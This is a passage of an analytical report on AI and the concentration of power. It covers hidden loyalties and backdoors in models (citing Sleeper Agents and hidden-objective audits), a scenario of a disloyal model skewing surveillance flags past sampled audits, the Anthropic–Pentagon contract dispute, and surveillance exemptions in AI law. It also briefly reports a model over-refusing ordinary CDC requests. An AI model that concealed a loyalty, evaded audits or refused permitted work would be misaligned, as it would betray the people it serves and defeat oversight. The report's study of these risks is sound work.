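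Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, teaching it to behave normally in tests but serve that person's interests at a decisive moment. If developers then used the model to help build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. A government could unknowingly buy such a model and install it in several ministries.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides experimental evidence that part of this is possible. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But a fixed response to a date is much simpler than a lasting loyalty, which would require the model to judge what whoever it secretly serves would want in situations nobody foresaw.

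Auditors can sometimes detect a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was able only to prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data. Most governments have the same limited access when they buy a commercial model.

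A disloyal model would be particularly useful to plotters if it ran inside a surveillance system. If it decided which of three million flagged people an analyst should look at, it could leave out the plotters and add their opponents. An auditor who checked a sample of its flags could easily miss a few dozen omissions. The model might also find blackmail material in private messages.

AI companies already use some models internally before releasing them, so a few insiders briefly have abilities nobody else has. This lead could grow if AI came to do most AI research, because the company with the best model would also improve it fastest. Hadshar suggests that a group far enough ahead could out-plan its opponents, hack into their military systems, or run a separate lobbying campaign for every member of Congress.

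Such a campaign would work better with personal data. A model given a politician's messages and details of their debts and friendships could better predict which offers or threats would sway them. Intelligence agencies hold data of this kind, and AI companies hold records of what their users ask. So the most worrying form of exclusive access may be access to both the best model and the most private data, which could happen if a company and a government formed a partnership or one took control of the other.

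Concentrated wealth could have a similar effect without a coup. Governments look after their citizens partly because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, Hadshar argues, officials would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Elections could continue but have less influence on what governments do. This would take much longer than a coup and be harder to notice. No company is close to that position yet, and Hadshar points out that none earns even 1% of the world's income.

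### Could an AI-assisted autocracy last?

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. AI that watched generals and ministers, and guards that could not change sides, would therefore protect a dictator against the most common threat.

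Hadshar gives further reasons to expect such a regime to last. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. A dictator's death might not end the regime if AI systems kept enforcing the dictator's wishes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks, meaning disasters from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

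A regime that kept power through its control of computing would still need to power, repair and eventually replace its computers. To get new chips, it would have to stay on good terms with TSMC, ASML and the governments that regulate them. A supply chain spread across several countries is therefore a real obstacle to permanent rule by any one of them, although it might not shorten an ordinary dictatorship of thirty or forty years. Foreign rivals could also threaten the regime unless it ruled the whole world.

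Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a pathway does not support the whole pathway. Handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still take those decisions back. By this standard, the case that AI could secure a lasting autocracy has large gaps. There is good evidence that a few companies control the hardware, that governments can watch whole populations, and that researchers can plant simple hidden behaviour in a model. But nobody has shown that AI can replace an army or a civil service, or that one group could keep a decisive lead long enough to use it.

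Market concentration is also a poor indicator of who might attempt a coup. TSMC has the highest share of any company in the tables above or the chip-making figures, but it has no plausible way to take over the United States. A president could control military AI without owning any data centres.

### Would autocrats believe their own data?

People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a ruler who represses them learns less about what they think. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts apply this to AI in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). They argue that models trained on what people say under censorship will misjudge dissent, most of all where repression is harshest. Officials add to the errors when they report what their superiors require. Police in Xinjiang had arrest quotas to fill, so a model trained on their reports would learn to reproduce the quotas.

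People can praise the government in every message, whatever they think of it. This is a serious weakness in using AI to govern, because a ruler needs to know whether a policy is causing anger. It matters less for breaking up an opposition movement, because it is much harder for people to organise a strike without meeting anyone or carrying a phone. A regime can also compensate for bad information by detaining too many people.

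### Do rivals with AI keep one another in check?

For now, one of the best protections against a coup by a company seems to be that many of the people who already hold power also have advanced AI, and they have every reason to stop somebody else from taking that power. No single developer used more than about 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A plotter at one company would have to worry about models held by several other companies, intelligence agencies and foreign governments.

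Competition among AI companies is a weaker safeguard against a coup by a head of state, who can use legal powers to requisition computers, classify research or order companies to cooperate. Rivals may also share suppliers, so a government that controlled a few cloud companies could disable many rivals at once. Hadshar warns that closer government supervision might make a company's power grab harder and an official's easier. Leaving companies alone would presumably have the opposite effect.

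Some people might prefer a single winner because a developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer groups would be able to use AI to make biological weapons. Hadshar takes this argument seriously but replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers, and that a race to become the single winner might make everyone more reckless. Her point about the race is persuasive, but her alternative relies on agreements that governments have yet to make.

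### What happens when the AI fails?

Language models still make confident mistakes, and a coup offers little chance to correct them. If a system sent soldiers to the wrong building or misread one general's intentions, the plotters might soon be in prison. They would also have to trust the AI to hand power to them. Hadshar notes that doubts about whether AI reliably pursues its users' goals could deter people from using it to seize power. Plotters who had removed most humans from the chain of command would have few people left to help them if the AI disobeyed.

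Unreliable AI is much less of an obstacle to keeping power than to seizing it. A government that already controls the courts can arrest the wrong person, release them a year later and suffer no consequences. Xinjiang's police platform was crude but still helped fill the camps. So it is quite possible that AI will strengthen existing autocracies well before anyone can use it to overthrow a democracy.

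### Can institutions adapt in time?

Successful coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. Courts, legislatures, elections and the press all make them difficult, and some are adapting to new technology. The *Chatrie* decision protected phone locations, but only after a decade of geofence warrants. A delay like that would be far too long if AI abilities changed sharply within months. A leader can also weaken institutions in advance. President Trump's dismissals, for example, left the American privacy board without a quorum.

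On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff barricaded the doors with furniture, members climbed over the fence, and within three hours all 190 members present had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. The court credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

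## Contracts between governments and AI companies

The South Korean soldiers who held back had to decide on the night, but a company that supplies AI to an army can decide months earlier by writing into the contract what the army may not do with it. Anthropic put such limits in its contract with the US Department of War, President Trump's name for the Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic remove the limits. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a risk to national security.

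### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on these agencies than on ordinary customers, and let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

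Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden request. A monitoring program in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If an analyst had broken the rules, the company would probably have found out only through a leak or from the department.

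### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

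Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would do little to prevent such surveillance, because agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant.

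Purchased data seems to have been central to the dispute. The Atlantic reported that the department offered to remove some wording that Anthropic disliked, but still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans, which could include their search histories, movements and card payments. OpenAI, which was negotiating its own contract, says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Both accounts could be true if the department does not consider analyzing purchased data to be surveillance.

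Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem hard to justify together, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

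Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of the contract.

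### The California ruling

The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. One, known as Section 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might use it to sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under this law and the president's order in March 2026. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

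The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The company produced evidence, which nobody rebutted, that a deployed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the department tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the government did not trust the company.

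Lin also found serious procedural faults. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, in four pages, while he was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not order the department to buy Claude, and both sides accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

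### The appeals ruling and the request for rehearing

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover the chance that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". The company's influence over the next version was therefore enough, even without a way to switch off the current one.

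The majority also gave weight to a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the record, the operation was the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the executive's questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin had noted that, before the designation, Amodei told the department the company had no objection.

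The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive than on the definition of risk. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because the company refused a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, since he threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused to sign. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's finding, since it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Both motives probably played a part. The refusal explains why the department wanted a different supplier, but the public quarrel better explains why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from business unrelated to the military.

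Judge Karen Henderson dissented, interpreting "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage". She concluded that it meant deceptive acts and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, called the decision troubling and said it created uncertainty for contractors. That worry is reasonable because every AI developer trains new versions of its models, so the majority's definition could apply to any developer that disagrees with the department.

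On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA, part of the department, had begun using it in April.

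### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. It said it had secured the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and that its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses but not the whole contract.

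| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with restrictions | "All lawful purposes" | The same |
| Watching Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Purchased data | Covered, as Anthropic apparently read its terms | Not mentioned | Covered if the tracking is "deliberate" |
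| NSA and similar agencies | Could use Claude | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Enforcement | Contract alone | OpenAI's own filters and staff | The same |

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the news site Axios, reported that the phrase "private information" in the first version did not prevent the use of data bought from brokers. OpenAI came under heavy criticism and negotiated new language within days. The main addition is a ban on the system being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The new language also says the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial data.

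This is a real improvement, but Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, explains that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave out incidental collection. The government does not count Americans whose communications are collected under Section 702 as people it intended to watch, and it could apply the same reasoning to data it buys. If the department bought phone location data to study a foreign port, it would know that the data included American sailors and tourists, but it could say that it was not deliberately tracking them.

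The word "surveillance" poses a different problem, because the government has long maintained that it covers collecting data but not what officials do with the data later. On this view, searching that data for an American's name is not surveillance. Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology but wrote in a personal capacity, asks whether the department could therefore use OpenAI's models to sort through data it already holds.

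A court might well reject the narrowest readings. Judges usually try to give each word in a contract some effect, and the reference to the "use" of purchased data would add nothing if the clause covered only collection. Following one named American through bought location records is "tracking" in any ordinary sense, so the new terms probably prohibit it. The terms are harder to apply when an analyst asks a model which of a million phones showed suspicious activity near a military base, because the model has examined the data from every phone but the analyst has not chosen any American to follow. The rules on Section 702 queries have the same weakness.

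The clause also begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". Government lawyers could argue that it prohibits only what those laws already prohibit, in which case it would add almost nothing. OpenAI says its contract fixes the standards as they stood when it signed, so a later change in the law would not loosen them. The published text supports this for weapons, since it cites a directive by its exact date. It is less clear for surveillance, because the text cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only by its original year, 1978, and Congress has amended the act many times since.

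Excluding intelligence agencies may be the most useful change, because the NSA and other intelligence agencies hold much of the most sensitive data. But The Intercept (2026) found the company's messages that week muddled, and Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another part of the department run a task for it. The two sides can also end the exclusion by signing a new agreement.

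OpenAI does have a better way than Anthropic to check whether the department is keeping its word. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs filters it can update, and has security-cleared engineers working alongside the customer. However, a filter can enforce only the rule somebody gives it. If the model receives a table of phone locations, the filter may be unable to detect whether the department bought the data or why. OpenAI's staff would then have to decide what "deliberate" means in a dispute with their own customer.

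### The May agreements and Memorandum 11

The department soon had other suppliers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. The fact sheet does not name the companies or describe the agreements' terms. The agreements presumably allow any lawful use, because Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract.

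On 5 June President Trump made much of the department's position policy for all national-security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can stop, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. The purpose is sensible, because a company could otherwise cut off a missile-warning system overnight, as Microsoft did with an Indian oil refiner's email in 2025.

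The rule could also affect safeguards, because a filter that refuses a request prevents somebody from using the system. If the rule covers OpenAI's filters, the company would need the government's approval to keep them or make them stricter. Agencies could approve them in advance, and might want to, because filters also catch mistakes and misuse by their own staff. But the government would then decide how strictly OpenAI could police the government's own use of the system.

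The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct". *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the policy will reach companies as contract requirements. A single refusal to sign a clause should not count as a pattern, but few companies will want to risk an agency interpreting the phrase more broadly.

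The memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following these rules. It defines terms such as "steerability" and "chain of command" but not surveillance, so what counts as surveillance still depends on existing law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises to respect civil liberties as lip service. This judgment is harsh, since a clear statement of responsibility could help an inspector general who finds a violation. But EPIC is right that the memorandum places no firm new limit on the surveillance of Americans, and under its last clause, nobody can enforce it in court.

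It also replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, signed in October 2024. Guidance under that memorandum prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required agencies to assess the risks of other sensitive uses. The White House calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened agencies with ideological mandates and left them dependent on single suppliers. A new governance policy for AI in national-security systems was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether officials issued it. A classified annex was due by the same date, so the public may never see some of the rules.

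### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army's Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid customers anywhere to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but its other work for the Israeli military continued.

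Microsoft could enforce its limit because the unit was using Microsoft's own data centres, whereas Anthropic handed over a model and could not see how the department used it. Microsoft also had much less to fear from its customer, because Israel could take its business elsewhere but could not shut the company out of the American government market. Microsoft's rule protected Palestinians, while the limits Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated mainly protect Americans.

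The case also shows that a supplier may achieve little. Microsoft said it did not look at its customers' content, and its earlier review of its work for the Israeli military had not uncovered the surveillance. It acted only after journalists reported what the unit was doing and some of its own employees had protested for months. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers and planned to store them with Amazon. There is no sign that the surveillance ended after Microsoft stopped helping with it.

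### Should governments or suppliers set the limits?

The best argument for leaving the decision to government is that citizens can vote out a president and challenge officials in court, but have neither power over the head of an AI company whose terms they dislike. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) objects that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Amodei himself agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

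Suppliers' limits can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court record contains no sign that anyone acted in bad faith. Michael made a more serious complaint, that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor idea, because a commander under attack should not have to wait for a company to answer the phone.

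Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its product. Engineers who have tested a model may know better than its buyers where it fails, and a manufacturer may reasonably decline to sell something for a purpose it considers unsafe. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because a model that does surveillance well may be more worrying than one that does it badly.

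The argument that government is accountable is much weaker for a search of purchased records than for a military strike that everybody can see. Voters cannot judge a secret programme, and people whose data an agency has bought can seldom sue. The law also lags behind the technology. The Supreme Court took a decade to rule on geofence warrants, and neither it nor Congress has settled whether agencies may buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to demand.

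Elected legislators should still make the final decision, because a company's principles can change with its management or finances. Until they do, a supplier should be free to refuse uses that the law does not yet address, provided it states its terms before the sale and does not interfere with a system already in use. The government should be equally free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic mostly met these conditions, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department also had alternatives, as Hegseth pointed out. It went well beyond choosing a different supplier when it used a security law against the company, which may discourage other suppliers from setting limits.

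The dispute is also good evidence that old surveillance law shapes the rules for AI, since an "any lawful use" clause allows whatever surveillance that law fails to prohibit. OpenAI's terms are somewhat more restrictive, but they use language that intelligence agencies have spent decades interpreting.

### What contracts can and cannot replace

Contracts have some advantages over legislation. OpenAI and the department rewrote their contract over a weekend, while Congress has argued about Section 702 for years. A contract can forbid things that are legal, protect foreigners whom domestic law doesn't cover, and require technical checks that aren't in any statute. It can also apply to classified work, if the supplier has staff cleared to see it.

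But a contract binds only the parties to it. If one company refuses to analyse purchased data, the department can ask another, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. A limit would be harder to avoid if every leading supplier insisted on it, but the May agreements make it unlikely that they all will. Competitors who agreed on such terms among themselves might also face problems under competition law.

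Enforcement is also difficult. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the department broke the terms. But standard federal contracts generally require a contractor to keep working until a dispute is settled, unless it has negotiated otherwise. A company would also have to be confident enough in its interpretation of "deliberate" to risk losing a large customer and now perhaps receiving a supply-chain designation. The people whose data is analysed have even less recourse. An American whose movements the department analysed in breach of the contract would probably never find out and, not being a party to the contract, would have little chance of enforcing it in court.

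## How AI laws treat surveillance and national security

A law can protect people who never signed a contract, and it can bind every supplier at once. The European Union's AI Act protects job applicants, benefit claimants and, to some extent, people whom police film in the street. But it does not apply to national security, the field of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. AI rules in Britain, China and the United States have broadly similar gaps.

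### What the EU AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". In the text the Council of the European Union published in 2024, the exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies.

Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of each use. If a company sells a tool to the police and an intelligence service later uses it for national security, the Act does not cover the service's use. If an intelligence service lends its own tool to detectives for a burglary inquiry, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the detectives must make sure the tool complies. A product sold for both policing and national security must meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence service can use it for national security without following the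 rules on use.

The Act's preamble justifies the military part of the exclusion on the grounds that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. It bases the national security part mainly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's general data-protection law and its directive on police data have similar exclusions, as the legal website Verfassungsblog points out.

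Lawmakers appear to have copied the EU AI Act's national security exclusion from an older exemption, but they also widened it. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded only military systems, and national governments added national security during the negotiations. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argues that the result contravenes earlier EU case law, in which the EU's top court limited the security exception to things governments do entirely by themselves. Under that case law, EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. A future ruling might therefore narrow the Act's exclusion. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines already call for a narrow reading, but they do not bind judges.

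### The ban on live face recognition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, such as murder and rape, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

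Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, officers can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Nobody may suffer an adverse legal decision because of a match alone. Under Recital 38 of the Act, these rules take precedence over the older directive on police data, so a force cannot use that directive to avoid them.

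This is much stricter than anything that binds American or British police nationally. The list of crimes does not include joining an unauthorised protest, for example. But it does include sabotage, environmental crime and participation in a criminal organisation, which a government hostile to a protest movement might try to stretch to cover protesters. Even a proper search for one kidnapper scans the face of everyone who walks past the camera.

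Article 5 also bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI did. European data-protection regulators had already fined Clearview tens of millions of euros, but the company has no office in the EU and disputes their authority. Another ban covers software that infers a person's race, religion or politics from their face, but it exempts the sorting of biometric data in law enforcement.

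### What applies in December 2026

The Act regulates many other surveillance tools as "high-risk" rather than banning them. These include software that searches recorded footage for a face, profiles suspects, or assesses the risk posed by migrants. Developers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can overrule it. Public bodies that use such a system must train the staff who supervise it, keep its logs for at least six months and, in most cases, assess its effect on fundamental rights.

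None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by 16 months. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Part of the Act | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
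| Ban on live face recognition by police, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Ban on scraping faces for databases | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for high-risk police, border and benefits systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 | No |

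The 16-month delay can postpone compliance by more than 16 months, because a system counts as "older" if its developer put it on the market before the duties start, and the developer can keep selling identical copies afterwards. A police force could buy a face-search tool in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and would not have to comply until August 2030 unless the design changed significantly. The delay gives police forces and their suppliers another 16 months to get systems classed as "older".

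### One face-search tool, two users

Suppose a European company sells a tool that compares an unknown face with recorded camera footage and a database of photographs. The EU's AI Act regulates this tool less strictly than live face recognition, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) describes. The table shows the rules for police once the Act's high-risk duties apply, and the rules for an intelligence service that uses the tool only for national security.

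| | Police | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted searches | Must be linked to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person | No limit in the Act |
| Approval | Court or administrative authority, within 48 hours | None under the Act |
| Records | Database searched, image matched, who checked the result | None under the Act |
| Acting on a match alone | Prohibited if it harms someone legally | Not prohibited by the Act |
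| Reports to regulators | Annual, without sensitive details | None |

The protection is weaker than the column for police suggests. Police do not need approval to use the tool for the "initial identification" of a suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. But police mostly want such a tool to identify unknown faces, and this use has led to the arrest of several innocent Americans. Two people must normally confirm a match separately, but national law can waive this requirement for police too.

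The intelligence service may still need a warrant or some other approval under national law, but the Act does not require it to use a tested system, keep useful logs or have somebody check the match. If it uses the tool to find a suspected terrorist and passes the name to the police, the Act arguably applies to the search, because the search no longer served only national security. But terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, so officials can often choose how to describe their purpose. The police may also never learn how the service found the name.

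The company has less freedom than the service. Court rulings that Vogiatzoglou describes suggest that EU data-protection law still applies to the company if the government orders it to search its customers' photographs. That protection is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the tool works.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other suitable measures.

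The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international human-rights law and democratic institutions. For Council of Europe members, that law includes the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved the warrants.

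The AI convention therefore gives people under surveillance little new protection, but it leaves their existing rights in place. The United States is not a party to the European human rights convention, so neither that convention nor its court would bind an American intelligence agency that searched Europeans' messages.

### British rules for intelligence agencies

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, and its intelligence agencies mainly follow older rules on warrants and personal data. Privacy International concludes that even when the government regulates AI, it still exempts the agencies from many rules, leaving them with "few guardrails or consequences". That conclusion underestimates the judicial commissioners and the tribunal, whose powers still apply when an analyst uses AI. But they were set up to judge whether surveillance is lawful and proportionate, and they have no detailed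 rules on the accuracy or testing of AI.

The Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate part for the intelligence services. This part gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by software, but the services can set aside most of its principles and rights when national security requires it. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that national security requires the exemption. Someone directly affected by a certificate can appeal, although few people will know that one affects them.

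Parliament extended this arrangement in 2025 through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which lets a minister designate joint work by police and an intelligence service so that the police follow the intelligence services' data rules. The government argues that investigators working on the same plot should not have to apply two sets of rules to the same file. That is a real problem, but the solution also moves some police work under the looser rules. A British detective using the face-search tool might therefore have different duties depending on whether the work had been designated as joint.

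In a 2021 paper, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, explained how it meant to use AI ethically. Publishing such a paper is better than saying nothing, but outsiders cannot enforce it.

### How China regulated chatbots so quickly

China has adopted detailed AI rules faster than any other large country. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. About two weeks later, regulators allowed the first group of Chinese chatbots to open to the public. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than six years after the law's first draft.

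The regulators could move quickly because most of the system already existed. They were already responsible for policing online content, and internet companies had staff and software for removing it. Since 2018, companies have had to carry out a security assessment before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since 2022, they have also had to register recommendation algorithms with the same potential, describing how the algorithms work and assessing their risks. The rules for generative AI applied both requirements to chatbots and added a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

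A 2024 technical standard sets out what developers must do. Staff must check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When tested on at least 500 questions it should refuse, the model must refuse at least 95%. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, since a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing everything. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered nationally.

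This lets Chinese regulators, unlike their Western counterparts, know which services exist, demand changes before launch, and add requirements such as labelling AI-generated pictures without building a new institution. The 2022 rules also benefit ordinary users by letting them turn off personalised recommendations, and they require delivery companies to protect their drivers' pay and rest.

The Chinese system gives the state a great deal of information about companies' AI, but it also combines safety checks with censorship. The same approval process checks a chatbot for discrimination and for whether it might criticise the party, and a developer cannot accept only the first test. Smaller companies also have to pay for the keyword lists and manual checks. The generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a police force that uses a language model internally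 does not have to register it, and citizens get hardly any information about the state's own AI.

### The United States without a general privacy law

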